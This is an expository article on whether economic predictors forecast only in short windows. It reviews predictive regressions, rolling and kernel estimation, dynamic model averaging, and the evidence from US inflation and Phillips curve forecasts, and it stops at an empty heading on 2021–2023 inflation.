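# Pockets of predictability in economic time series: the evidence that forecasting variables matter only in short windows

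## What it means for a forecasting variable to matter only in short windows

Pockets of predictability are periods in which one variable's current value helps to forecast another's later value, separated by longer periods in which it does not. Economic forecasters call the first variable a predictor. For example, they use the unemployment rate to forecast inflation, and interest rates or the ratio of dividends to share prices to forecast stock returns. Much of the older evidence on predictors comes from fitting a single equation to decades of data, which assumes that the link between predictor and outcome stays constant.

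Koop and Korobilis's *Bayesian Dynamic Variable Selection in High Dimensions* (2023) treats it as a stylised fact, meaning a pattern common enough for economists to take as a starting point, that economic predictors are "short-lived" and help to forecast "only in short periods of the sample". It cites three studies. For US inflation, their own *Forecasting Inflation Using Dynamic Model Averaging* (2011, journal version 2012) found that the set of good predictors changes substantially over time. For monthly returns on the S&P 500 index, Dangl and Halling's *Predictive Regressions with Time-Varying Coefficients* (2011) found that models whose coefficients change over time did better than models with fixed coefficients. For exchange rates, Byrne, Korobilis and Ribeiro's *On the Sources of Uncertainty in Exchange Rate Predictability* (2014) found that models beat the usual benchmark when they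 allowed coefficients to change suddenly rather than smoothly. A later draft (2016) found the gains from highly variable coefficients at horizons beyond one month, with estimation uncertainty among the main obstacles at one month.

In an earlier draft of their paper, Koop and Korobilis mention "pockets of predictability" as another name for such periods and credit it to *Pockets of Predictability* (2018), by Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann. Andersen and Sornette had already used the phrase in the title of a 2005 article on complex adaptive systems, which they tested on financial time series and other data. Farmer and his co-authors described a US stock market in which short periods of significant predictability sit between long periods with "little or no evidence" of it. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance* (2023), they changed this to long periods with "no return predictability".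 That is a stronger claim, since failing to find an effect in noisy data does not show that the effect is absent. Other econometricians prefer the term "episodic predictability", used in *Predictability Tests Robust against Parameter Instability* (2023), for predictors that seem to have predictive power only in certain periods.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The statement that a predictor matters only in short windows runs together three claims:

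1. The predictor's coefficient, the amount by which the forecast moves when the predictor moves by one unit, changes over time.
2. The coefficient is close to zero most of the time.
3. A forecaster can recognise the good periods while they last.

A predictor whose coefficient varies between 0.4 and 0.6 is useful in every year of the sample. A forecaster using it needs a model with a time-varying coefficient but has no reason to look for pockets of predictability. Dangl and Halling report that time-varying coefficients beat fixed ones for stocks, which supports the claim that forecasting variables matter only in short windows but does not establish it.

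Whether coefficients change over time at all is less settled than the phrase "stylised fact" suggests. In 2018 Devpura and colleagues re-estimated the coefficients of 14 predictors of US stock returns date by date. They called a variable's predictive ability time-varying if between 25% and 90% of its p-values fell below a threshold such as 0.05, and seven of the 14 met this criterion. *Testing for Stationary or Persistent Coefficient Randomness in Predictive Regressions* (2023) applies a formal test to the same 14 variables and does not reject a constant coefficient for any of them at the 5% level. The 2018 criterion is weaker evidence because, if the estimation sample grows over time, the p-value of a small but constant coefficient can fall from high to low merely as data accumulate, and the criterion would count this as time variation. However, the formal test can easily miss a real change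 in data as noisy as stock returns.

A pocket can exist without anyone being able to recognise it in time to use it. After other researchers found a coding error in the published work on stock market pockets, Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024), in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*, argued that the error affected only the question of whether investors could have found the pockets in real time, not whether pockets exist. They compared the situation to recessions. Several studies find stock returns more predictable in recessions than in expansions, but the dates of a recession become public only months afterwards, so no investor could have acted on them. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann cautioned that the comparison is imperfect, since future returns may have biased the dating of their pockets. The distinction is still sound. A historian of markets may only need to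 know that a pocket existed, but someone forecasting next month's inflation needs to recognise it while it lasts.

### How economists judge a predictor

The basic tool is the predictive regression, a regression of next period's outcome on something observed this period:

yₜ₊₁ = α + βxₜ + εₜ₊₁

Here y is the outcome (such as inflation), x is the predictor, β is its coefficient, and ε is the part of the outcome that the predictor doesn't explain. With several predictors, x and β become lists. If β is zero, the predictor is useless and the best forecast is the constant α.

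Economists can judge such an equation by its in-sample fit or by its out-of-sample forecasts. In-sample fit is how closely the fitted line follows the data when α and β are estimated on all of those same data. The usual measure, R², is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictor accounts for. An out-of-sample forecast uses only the data available at the time. For example, an economist estimates the equation on data up to March and forecasts April, then adds April's outcome to the data and estimates again to forecast May. Out-of-sample R² compares the squared errors of these forecasts with those of a benchmark, and it is negative when the benchmark did better.

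For stock returns, the usual benchmark is the prevailing mean, the average of all past returns. For exchange rates, it is the random walk forecast, which sets next month's rate equal to today's. Neither uses a predictor, and both are hard to beat. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, report that the annual return on US stocks exceeded the short-term interest rate by an average of 6.04% from 1927 to 2005, with a standard deviation of 19.17%. Variation that large makes a predictor's signal hard to detect, and most predictors fail. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, checked 29 variables from more recent articles and found that more than a third were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest performed poorly out-of-sample.

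An out-of-sample test is unreliable if it uses information that nobody had at the forecast date. This look-ahead bias can enter at any step. Welch and Goyal found an example in a predictor that Lettau and Ludvigson had built from consumption, wealth and income using a preliminary regression. When that regression was run on the full sample, the variable was one of the best predictors in the study, with an out-of-sample R² of 16.78% for annual returns. When the regression was run each year on only the data available by then, the R² fell to −4.33%, which means the variable predicted returns worse than the prevailing mean did.

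To locate good and bad periods, economists track the squared error difference, the benchmark's squared forecast error minus the model's:

SEDₜ = (yₜ − benchmark forecast)² − (yₜ − model forecast)²

The benchmark's squared forecast error minus the model's is positive when the model did better. Welch and Goyal plot the running total of this difference, so an upward slope marks years in which a predictor helped and a downward slope marks years in which it did harm. Any single value is mostly luck, so only a sustained rise indicates a pocket. An average over the whole sample can hide that rise if the good years are few. Casini (2018), in *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure*, describes the reverse case, in which a method forecasts well for years, badly from 2007 to 2012, and well again afterwards. A comparison of long-run averages may not reveal the bad years.

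The raw difference is also tilted against the model. Suppose the predictor is worthless, so that the true β is zero. The benchmark amounts to setting β at zero, which is correct. The economist who runs the regression has to estimate β, comes up with some small non-zero number, and thereby adds noise to every forecast. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, showed how to correct for this. Write ŷ₁ for the benchmark forecast and ŷ₂ for the regression's. A line of algebra gives

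SED = 2(y − ŷ₁)(ŷ₂ − ŷ₁) − (ŷ₂ − ŷ₁)²

With a worthless predictor, the product on the left averages about zero, because the benchmark's error is unrelated to the direction in which the regression departs from the benchmark. The squared term, with its minus sign, is never positive, and it represents the accuracy lost to noise. The Clark–West test adds this term back and checks whether the average of what remains is above zero, using a t-statistic threshold of 1.282 at the 10% level and 1.645 at the 5% level. In 48 sets of simulations, a test designed to wrongly credit a worthless predictor 10% of the time did so in a median of about 8% of cases. The same test without the correction did so in under 1%, which shows how heavily the raw comparison favours the benchmark.

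Because of this correction, a model can pass the Clark–West test even when its actual squared errors are larger than the benchmark's. Passing means that the predictor carries some information about the outcome, but a forecaster would not necessarily have gained by using the model.

### Letting the coefficient move

The simplest way to follow a changing coefficient β is to estimate it over a rolling window, such as the last five years of data, and move the window forward one period at a time. Each estimate weights all observations inside the window equally and ignores the rest. A shorter window picks up changes faster but gives noisier estimates. Because of this trade-off, a rolling window may not improve forecasts. Hall, Tavlas and Wang (2023), in *Forecasting inflation*, tried a range of moving windows on inflation in the United States, the euro area and the United Kingdom and found no clear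 benefit.

A kernel replaces the abrupt edge of a rolling window with weights that decline as observations get further from the date of interest. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2021), in a later draft of *Pockets of Predictability*, use a kernel that reaches back two and a half years and weights each observation in proportion to 1 − (age/2.5)², with age in years. An observation halfway back counts three quarters as much as the newest, and the more recent half of the window carries 69% of the total weight, against 50% in a rolling window of the same length. They argue that this suits predictability that builds up and fades gradually, since the most recent data then resemble the present most closely.

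A time-varying parameter regression builds the change into the model itself:

βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

The coefficient β follows a random walk, so each period's value equals the previous period's plus a random shock η. It is hard to decide how large the shocks are. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler avoided this problem in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging* (2010), where they predicted the thickness of metal strip leaving a rolling mill. They used an older engineering device, the forgetting factor λ, which is a number slightly below one. Before each new observation, they divide the variance of the current estimate by λ, so λ = 0.99 raises the variance by about 1%. When the observation arrives, they shift the estimate in proportion to the latest forecast error, and the shift is larger when the variance is larger. With λ below one, the estimate never settles towards a constant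 as it would at λ = 1, where the variance only shrinks.

This procedure gives an observation j periods old the weight λʲ. The weights of all past observations add up to 1/(1 − λ), the effective window. For quarterly data with λ = 0.99, the effective window is 100 quarters, or 25 years, and an observation five years old counts about 80% as much as the latest one. With λ = 0.95, the window is five years and the same observation counts about 35% as much. Koop and Korobilis considered values from 0.95 to 0.99 reasonable for inflation and used 0.99 as their benchmark.

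With those settings, estimates adapt slowly relative to the length of a short pocket. Suppose a coefficient jumps away from zero and stays at its new value for two years. By the end of the two years, the estimate has moved only about 8% of the way to the new value at λ = 0.99 and about 34% at λ = 0.95, because the data from the pocket carry only that share of the total weight. Koop and Korobilis allow for quicker change through dynamic model averaging, which shifts weight between whole models each period according to their recent accuracy. The forgetting factor must also be chosen, and its best value may change over time. *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* (2019) criticises Dangl and Halling's approach for in effect holding the factor constant over time and identical across models. It instead keeps adjusting the factor to minimise the expected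 error of the next forecast.

A random-walk coefficient also fits pockets poorly because nothing pulls it back to zero. After a period of predictability, it stays where the last shock left it until another shock moves it. The model describes a drifting coefficient, not one that is zero most of the time with occasional bursts.

All of these methods can use either a one-sided window, which contains only data from before a date, or a two-sided window, which contains data from before and after it. Suppose a pocket opens when the coefficient jumps from zero to 0.5, and it stays there for several years. On the opening day, a one-sided window of 60 months contains no data from the pocket, so its estimate is about zero. A two-sided window with 30 months on either side already gives about 0.25, half the true value. The two-sided estimate is better for describing the history of a relationship, but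 using it to forecast introduces look-ahead bias because it relies on data that were not yet available. *Pockets of Predictability: A Replication* centers on this problem in the original stock market study, which described a one-sided kernel but used a two-sided one in part of its code.

### A worked example

Suppose the predictor and the error term each have variance one, and β is 0.5 in 15% of the sample and zero in the rest. Inside the pocket, the predictor contributes 0.5² = 0.25 to the outcome's variance and the error contributes 1, so R² is 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

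The standard regression fits one constant coefficient to the whole sample, and its estimate comes out near the average, 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. The variance it explains is 0.075², about 0.0056, while the outcome's total variance is 1 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 1.0375. R² is therefore about 0.5%, which makes the predictor look almost worthless even though it is strong 15% of the time.

The statistical evidence is diluted in the same way. In 50 years of monthly data, the pocket would cover 90 of 600 months. An economist who knew its dates would expect a t-statistic of about 4.7 for the coefficient inside it, but pooling all 600 months would reduce the expected t-statistic to about 1.8. That is below the conventional threshold of 1.96, so an economist who pooled the data might well drop the variable. Signals in daily stock returns are far weaker. The highest full-sample R² among the four predictors of Farmer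 and colleagues was 0.053%.

### Flexible models also fit noise

Letting the coefficient move freely helps a forecaster exploit the pocket in this example, but the errors it introduces offset most of the gain. Suppose the 90 months run consecutively, and a forecaster who does not know about the pocket re-estimates β every month on the previous 60. Perfect knowledge of the pocket would cut the total squared error by 0.25 a month, or 22.5 over its life. The rolling estimate takes five years to catch up, so it cuts the total by only about 17. When the pocket closes, the estimate takes another five years to come back down, which adds about 5 to the total. An estimate from 60 observations also has a sampling error with a variance of about 1/60, which adds about 1/60 in each of the 600 months, or 10 in all. The net reduction is about 2, out of a total squared error of more than 600.

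Adding two worthless predictors to the same regression triples the loss from noise to about 30. The forecaster now does worse than the benchmark by nearly 20, although the useful predictor is as good as before. This is why Koop and Korobilis object to time-varying parameter regressions that keep every predictor in the equation at all dates, because with many predictors such models often over-fit in-sample and then forecast poorly. A useless predictor adds noise if it stays in the model with an estimated coefficient near zero, but not if it is dropped.

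A regression with fixed coefficients can also overfit if it has enough of them. Welch and Goyal put nearly all their predictors into one "kitchen sink" regression for annual stock returns. Its R² was 13.81% in-sample and −139.03% out-of-sample, and its typical out-of-sample forecast error was about six percentage points a year larger than that of the prevailing mean.

A search for pockets adds another source of error because it repeats the same test at many dates. If the economist splits the 600 months into ten five-year blocks and tests a worthless predictor in each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one block looks significant is about 40%. With 14 unrelated worthless predictors there are 140 tests, and the economist should expect seven false pockets. Farmer and colleagues acknowledge that their own procedure, which runs many overlapping tests, will find some pockets even where there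 is no predictability, and that the number found should be compared with the number that chance alone would produce.

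## Inflation: Phillips curve forecasts and dynamic model averaging

Inflation is the first example Koop and Korobilis give of their stylised fact, and its best-known predictor is the unemployment rate. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips found that wages in the United Kingdom rose fastest when unemployment was low between 1861 and 1957. Economists call this relationship the Phillips curve. Clement (2001), in *The Magic's Gone*, gives the usual explanation. When few people are out of work, employers bid up wages to attract staff. Higher wages increase firms' costs and households' spending, and both push up prices.

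In US data the simple version held for about a decade. The economists Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian plotted unemployment against inflation over the following year and found a clear negative relationship in the 1960s but almost none from 1970 to 1999. Forecasters had meanwhile moved to a version that predicts the change in inflation instead of its level:

πₜ₊₄ − πₜ = μ + βuₜ + vₜ₊₄

Here πₜ is inflation over the past four quarters, πₜ₊₄ is inflation over the next four, u is the unemployment rate and v is the forecast error. β is negative, so the model forecasts falling inflation when unemployment is high. It forecasts no change when unemployment equals −μ/β, a rate called the NAIRU (non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment). In the data for 1960 to 1983, the NAIRU was about 6%, and unemployment of 5% implied that inflation would rise by 0.6 percentage points over the next year, so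 β = −0.6 and μ = 3.6. The line for 1984 to 1999 was much flatter. Unemployment of 4% implied a rise of about one point on the earlier line but only a quarter of a point on the later one.

The generalised Phillips curve adds other predictors and past inflation:

yₜ = φ + β₁x₁,ₜ₋₁ + … + βₘxₘ,ₜ₋₁ + γ₁yₜ₋₁ + γ₂yₜ₋₂ + εₜ

where y is inflation and each x is a predictor observed one quarter earlier. Unemployment is then only one candidate among measures of economic activity, interest rates, money growth, commodity prices and surveys of expected inflation.

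### Good and bad episodes

Atkeson and Ohanian (2001), in *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, tested Phillips curve equations against a naive forecast, which assumes that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the past year. From 1984 to 1999, none of the equations was more accurate than the naive forecast. According to Clement, the naive forecast was 88% more accurate than the textbook equation, at least 4% more accurate than one using an index of 85 activity indicators, and about as accurate as one that added past unemployment and inflation. Federal Reserve staff forecasts, from a briefing called the Greenbook, had errors 1.01 times those of the naive forecast from 1984 to 1996. Atkeson and Ohanian concluded that economists should abandon the search for a better Phillips curve forecast.

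Their conclusion depends on the years they chose. Stock and Watson (2008), in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, reviewed 15 years of research and then ran 192 forecasting procedures on US data from 1953 to early 2008. Their benchmark was their own UC-SV model (unobserved components with stochastic volatility), which splits inflation into a slow-moving trend and temporary noise, lets the volatility of each change over time, and uses the current trend as the forecast. The table divides the root mean squared error of several other forecasts of consumer price inflation a year ahead by that of UC-SV, so a number below one means the forecast was more accurate than UC-SV.

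| Forecast | 1968–76 | 1977–84 | 1985–92 | 1993–2000 | 2001–07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate and past inflation | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Average of many activity-based forecasts | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.11 | 1.30 |
| Triangle model | – | 0.94 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| Naive forecast | 1.23 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Past inflation only (autoregression) | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.03 | 1.39 |

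Robert Gordon's triangle model combines unemployment with past inflation and supply variables such as food, energy and import prices. Activity-based forecasts were more accurate than UC-SV on average until the early 1990s and less accurate afterwards. Atkeson and Ohanian tested the Phillips curve against the naive forecast in years when the naive forecast did unusually well; it had been weak before 1985.

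Forecast accuracy also varied within these sub-periods. For consumer prices, the triangle model forecast well in the late 1990s, although on average it was 14% worse than the benchmark from 1993 to 2000. Across three broad inflation measures, Stock and Watson found that both the triangle model and the simpler unemployment equation did well in the early 1980s, the early 1990s and around 1999, and badly around 1985 and in the mid-1990s. When the unemployment equation forecast well, so did equations using other activity variables, which makes it less likely that each good episode was due to chance in one variable. These equations don't provide independent evidence, though, because output, employment and unemployment rise and fall together.

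#### When the Phillips curve helped

Stock and Watson compared the episodes when Phillips curve forecasts did well with the unemployment gap, the difference between unemployment and its long-run trend. The forecasts were substantially better than UC-SV when the gap was larger than about 1.5 percentage points in either direction, and worse when unemployment was near its trend. Their performance was less closely related to the change in unemployment, and Stock and Watson found only limited support for the idea that Phillips curves work best when inflation is volatile.

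A forecaster could not have used this pattern at the time. Stock and Watson measured the gap with data from before and after each date, and located the good episodes with a two-sided, 15-quarter window. They state that the patterns "cannot yet be used to improve forecasts". They also tried a rule that a forecaster could have followed. Each quarter, it picks whichever of UC-SV and the triangle model had the smaller errors over the previous four quarters. For consumer prices, the rule did slightly worse than always using UC-SV, with relative errors of 1.02 in 1985–92, 1.05 in 1993–2000 and 1.01 in 2001–07.

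Dotsey, Fujita and Stark (2018), in *Do Phillips Curves Conditionally Help to Forecast Inflation?*, were more pessimistic. They used a test of whether one forecast beats another in particular economic conditions, and Phillips curve forecasts were mostly inferior even when the comparison allowed for those conditions. The exceptions came when the economy was weak, and they disappeared after 1984. These results match Stock and Watson's for high unemployment but not for low unemployment, when Dotsey and colleagues found the Phillips curve less accurate.

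Some of the apparent instability may also be noise. Stock and Watson report a 2006 study in which Todd Clark and Michael McCracken simulated how much error ratios vary by chance. Clark and McCracken found instability in the coefficients on the output gap, but concluded that a stable Phillips curve could have produced much of the poor performance since the 1980s. The period from 1990 to 2003 has only 14 annual forecast errors that don't overlap, too few to measure a ratio of error variances with any precision.

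#### Predictors other than unemployment

Asset prices are plausible predictors of inflation and output because investors look ahead. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, tested predictors such as interest rates, stock prices, exchange rates, house prices and gold prices in seven countries, using quarterly data for 1959 to 1999. For each predictor, they forecast inflation and output a year ahead and divided the mean squared error by that of an autoregression, separately for 1971–84 and 1985–99.

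Of the 211 combinations of an asset price, a country and an inflation measure, 18% beat the autoregression only in the first period, 29% only in the second, and 6% in both. If success in the two periods were independent, about 9% would have beaten it in both, so a good record in 1971–84 was no reason to expect a good one later. Output forecasts showed the same pattern. Using the gap between long-term and short-term US interest rates to forecast output growth cut the squared error by about half in the first period (a ratio of 0.48) and more than doubled it in the second (2.51).

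Measures of real activity were the only group that usually helped forecast inflation, and even they became less useful. In the United States, the ratio for the unemployment gap rose from 0.75 to 1.02. In *Inflation Forecasting*, a later NBER research summary, Stock and Watson likewise describe models using asset prices or money as even less stable than those using activity.

These results could come from a large pool of useless predictors, some of which forecast well by chance in each period. Stock and Watson checked this with a test for nested models, and most of the improvements on the autoregression were significant at the 5% level. About a quarter of the asset-price forecasts of inflation beat the benchmark in the first period and 36% in the second. If most of those improvements were significant, there were far more of them than the one in twenty expected by chance. This is good evidence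 that some predictors worked for a while, but the evidence on how much they helped is weaker, because an autoregression is easy to beat. In 2001–07 the autoregression's error for US consumer prices was 39% above that of UC-SV, so a predictor could have beaten it by a wide margin without being useful.

### How dynamic model averaging works

Picking last year's best model is a crude way to follow changing predictors. Dynamic model averaging moves weight between models more gradually. Koop and Korobilis applied it to US inflation with 14 predictors:

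- unemployment, housing starts, and growth in employment, GDP, consumption and residential investment
- two indices from surveys of purchasing managers, one of overall business conditions and one of supplier deliveries
- the three-month Treasury bill rate, the spread between ten-year and three-month rates, the Dow Jones index and money growth
- commodity prices and the University of Michigan's survey of expected inflation

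Each of the 14 predictors is either in or out of a model, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 models. All of them contain a constant and two past values of inflation. The earlier *Real-Time Inflation Forecasting in a Changing World* (Groen, Paap and Ravazzolo, 2009) also averages over sets of predictors, but as Koop and Korobilis describe it, each predictor is included at every date or not at all. Dynamic model averaging lets the set change from quarter to quarter.

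The direct way to do this is to estimate the probability of moving from each model to each other model. With 16,384 models, that means estimating about 268 million probabilities from fewer than 200 quarters of data. Raftery and his co-authors replaced them all with a single number, a second forgetting factor α, which is unrelated to the constant α in the predictive regression. The procedure starts by giving every model the same probability, then repeats four steps each quarter.

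1. For each model, a separate Kalman filter, the updating procedure that the first forgetting factor λ governs, produces a forecast. Its output is a normal distribution for next quarter's inflation, whose variance reflects both ordinary forecast errors and uncertainty about the coefficients.
2. The forecaster raises each model's probability to the power α and rescales the results so that they add up to one. With α below one, this pulls the probabilities slightly towards equality.
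3. The forecast is the average of the 16,384 forecasts, weighted by these probabilities. In a variant called dynamic model selection, the forecaster uses only the model with the highest probability.
4. Once inflation is known, the forecaster multiplies each model's probability by its predictive likelihood and rescales again. The predictive likelihood is the height of the model's forecast distribution at the inflation rate that actually occurred, so it is large when the outcome landed where the model put most of its probability.

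Suppose two models each start with a probability of one half. Once inflation is observed, the predictive likelihoods are 0.4 for model A and 0.1 for model B. Multiplying gives 0.20 and 0.05, which rescale to 80% and 20%, or odds of 4 to 1 in favor of model A. Before the next forecast, raising the odds to the power α = 0.99 reduces them to about 3.94 to 1. If the two likelihoods are swapped in the next quarter, the odds become 3.94 × 0.1/0.4, or 0.99 to 1. Model B is now slightly ahead because its success is more recent.

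Over many quarters, the small pull towards equal weights has a large effect. Suppose that A's predictive likelihood is 5% higher than B's every quarter. With α = 1, the odds in favour of A would grow without limit. With α = 0.99 they settle at about 125 to 1, and with α = 0.95 at about 2.5 to 1. If B then becomes the better model by the same margin, the odds take about 17 years to return to even at α = 0.99, and about three and a half years at α = 0.95. A short pocket in which the predictor helps only a little would end before the weights had adjusted. Weights can move much faster when one model forecasts far better than another, because the size of the update depends on the likelihoods.

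Koop and Korobilis compute inclusion probabilities to see which predictors matter. A predictor's inclusion probability at a given date is the combined probability of the 8,192 models that contain it.

### The inflation experiment

Koop and Korobilis used quarterly US data from 1960Q1 to 2008Q4 and two inflation measures, the GDP deflator and the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). They forecast inflation over the next one, four and eight quarters, starting in 1970. They made each forecast with the data as published at the time and judged it against the final, revised figures. Their main settings were α = λ = 0.99, and they also report results for 0.95.

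The competitors included UC-SV, a random walk forecast, ordinary regressions on all past data or on the last 40 quarters, and a time-varying parameter regression with all 14 predictors. They also included model averaging without forgetting (α = λ = 1), which gives a quarter from the 1960s as much influence as a recent one. The table shows root mean squared errors relative to UC-SV, calculated from the mean squared errors that Koop and Korobilis report.

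| Forecast | GDP deflator, 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | PCE, 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic averaging, α = λ = 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Dynamic selection, α = λ = 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Averaging without forgetting | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Regression on last 40 quarters, all predictors | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1.21 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
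| Time-varying regression, all predictors | 1.28 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| Random walk | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.29 | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 |

Dynamic averaging beat UC-SV by 6% to 15%. The time-varying regression with every predictor was worse than UC-SV throughout, and one quarter ahead it was also worse than the random walk. Koop and Korobilis also compared their GDP deflator forecasts with the Greenbook's, which were public only up to 2003. One quarter ahead, the average absolute error of dynamic averaging was 12% smaller than the Greenbook's with settings of 0.99 and 15% smaller with settings of 0.95. Four quarters ahead, the Greenbook was about 10% better than the 0.99 version and about as accurate as the 0.95 version.

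Small models received most of the weight. At the one-quarter horizon, the average model contained between zero and three predictors for almost the whole period, and at longer horizons it almost never had more than four. With equal weights on all 16,384 models, the average would be seven.

Seven predictors had an inclusion probability above 0.5 at some date, for some horizon and inflation measure. Inflation expectations, the Treasury bill rate and housing starts were usually the most important of these, followed by unemployment, money growth, the interest rate spread and employment. At the one-quarter horizon, the Treasury bill rate was a good predictor in the 1970s, but its inclusion probability fell sharply around 1980. Survey expectations of inflation were a poor predictor early on but the dominant one after the mid-1980s. Unemployment, the original Phillips curve variable, was unimportant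 one quarter ahead but mattered somewhat at longer horizons, particularly early in the sample. Housing starts also mattered more at longer horizons.

Research using other methods supports the result for surveys. Stock and Watson (2008) describe a 2007 study by Ang, Bekaert and Wei in which survey forecasts nearly always beat the best univariate model (one that uses only past inflation) from 1985 to 2002. Koop and Korobilis suggest that surveys may have become more reliable once inflation became less volatile, though they say they are reluctant to draw many economic explanations from a forecasting exercise.

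The Treasury bill rate helped for roughly a decade and survey expectations for more than two decades, so these windows are not short. The experiment is good evidence that the best set of predictors changes over time, but it gives much weaker support to Koop and Korobilis's later claim that predictors are "short-lived".

### Do changing weights show changing relevance?

A method that allows relationships to change can forecast well for other reasons. Averaging without forgetting beat UC-SV in every column of the table, and its improvement in squared error was between about a third and 70% of the improvement from dynamic averaging at α = λ = 0.99. That part of the gain comes from combining many small models, which reduces noise even if the relationships never change.

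The remainder seems to come more from changing models than from changing coefficients. Koop and Korobilis also held each model's coefficients constant (λ = 1) while letting the weights adapt (α = 0.99). Squared errors were at most about 5% higher than with λ = 0.99, and slightly lower for PCE inflation one quarter ahead. Dynamic selection with fast-changing weights and slow coefficients (α = 0.95, λ = 0.99) had a one-quarter squared error 20% lower for the GDP deflator, and a third lower for PCE, than with the settings reversed. They conclude that letting models change matters more than letting coefficients change, at least in their data. The result is less clear with averaging instead of selection, since slow weights and fast coefficients did about 4% better for the GDP deflator at four and eight quarters.

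Koop and Korobilis describe their results as highly robust to α and λ. That is fair for the typical size of the forecast errors, but less so for the forecast distributions, their preferred criterion. They score the distributions by summing log predictive likelihoods, so higher is better. For the GDP deflator one quarter ahead, dynamic averaging scored −45.6 at α = λ = 0.99, ahead of UC-SV at −49.9. At α = λ = 0.95, it scored −59.0 and fell behind UC-SV. The same reversal occurs for PCE inflation.

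The best results also benefit from hindsight, since a forecaster in 1970 could not have known that 0.95 with dynamic selection would do best over the next four decades. Koop and Korobilis note that one could choose α and λ each quarter from past accuracy, but that this would multiply an already heavy computation. The row for α = λ = 0.99, values they took from Raftery and his co-authors, is therefore the safer guide to what a forecaster could have achieved.

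Stock and Watson's figures for consumer prices imply that about three quarters of UC-SV's total squared error from 1968 to 2007 came before 1985, when inflation was high and volatile. Any average over 1970 to 2008 therefore mostly measures performance in those early years, which is also when Phillips curves did well. Dynamic averaging could have lost to UC-SV for most of the 1990s and still have had a lower average error over the full period.

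#### Weights can move by luck

Inclusion probabilities can change even if no predictor's relevance does. Suppose that two models have the same expected accuracy in every period, and their forecasts always lie 0.3 standard deviations of the forecast error apart. Each quarter one of them comes closer by chance, and the weights shift towards it. With α = 0.99, these chance differences accumulate over decades. About a third of the time, one of the two models would hold more than 89% of the weight, and a plot of the probabilities would show long spells in which each appeared to dominate. With α = 0.95, one model would hold more than 71% of the weight about a third of the time, because past performance is discounted faster.

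Inclusion probabilities are hardest to interpret when predictors are correlated. If two variables carry nearly the same information about inflation, models with either one forecast almost equally well, and small differences decide which gets the weight. For example, short-term interest rates and surveys of expected inflation both reflect what people think inflation will be, and housing starts and unemployment both move with the business cycle. A fall in one variable's inclusion probability may mean only that a substitute has taken over. Stock and Watson's finding that activity variables succeed and fail together is consistent with this. One response is to combine related variables before averaging. *UK Macroeconomic Forecasting with Many Predictors* (Koop and Korobilis, 2009) does this by summarising blocks such as prices, housing and finance in a few factors each. This makes it easier to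 see whether a type of information has lost its value, but not which variable to watch.

Abrupt changes are harder to attribute to slow accumulation, but they rest on very few observations. Koop and Korobilis report several cases in which a probability moved from near zero to near one, or back, within a quarter or two. To go from 5% to 95% in two quarters, the odds must change by a factor of 361, or 19 per quarter. If two models have equally wide forecast distributions, the odds change by a factor of 19 when one model's forecast is exactly right and the other's is off by about 2.4 standard deviations. The one or two quarters of surprising inflation behind a sudden switch may mark a real change, as the early 1980s plausibly did, but an isolated shock could produce the same jump.

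### Why the relationship might change

The most common explanation is monetary policy. In an FRBSF Economic Letter (2002), Kevin Lansing of the San Francisco Fed lists three possible causes: a new policy regime can change what people expect inflation to be, demographic shifts can change the NAIRU, and changes in productivity can affect how much wage growth raises prices. The third fits the late 1990s. According to Stock and Watson, strong productivity growth that statisticians had not yet measured held inflation down during the boom of that period. Atkeson and Ohanian suggested that calmer business cycles, steadier policy and less volatile inflation since the 1980s had weakened the relationship.

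A second possibility is that the relationship is stable but non-linear. If inflation responds to unemployment only when the labour market is very tight or very slack, a linear equation will seem to work in some years and fail in others even though the relationship has not changed. Stock and Watson's result for gaps above 1.5 points fits this, and *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (2026) cites a 2011 study arguing that slack affects inflation only beyond certain thresholds. If so, pockets of predictability in inflation would have a cause that forecasters could watch for. However, non-linear models have not forecast well. Stock and Watson (2008) describe a study by Massimiliano Marcellino that tried 28 of them on US inflation from 1980 to 2004 and found little or no improvement.

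Economists may also be measuring slack badly. Gordon (2013), in *The Phillips Curve is Alive and Well*, found that the slope is stable once the model allows for the greater effect of short-term unemployment (spells of 26 weeks or less). *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* reports that Conti (2021) improved forecasts of Italian inflation with a composite indicator of labour market slack and obtained a more stable curve. But when Stock and Watson replaced the total unemployment rate with the rate for spells under five weeks, their consumer price forecasts for 1993–2000 got worse, with the error relative to UC-SV rising from 1.28 to 1.73. Their measure is much narrower than Gordon's, so this does not refute Gordon's finding, but a stable slope in a fitted model does not guarantee good forecasts.

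### The inflation of 2021–2023

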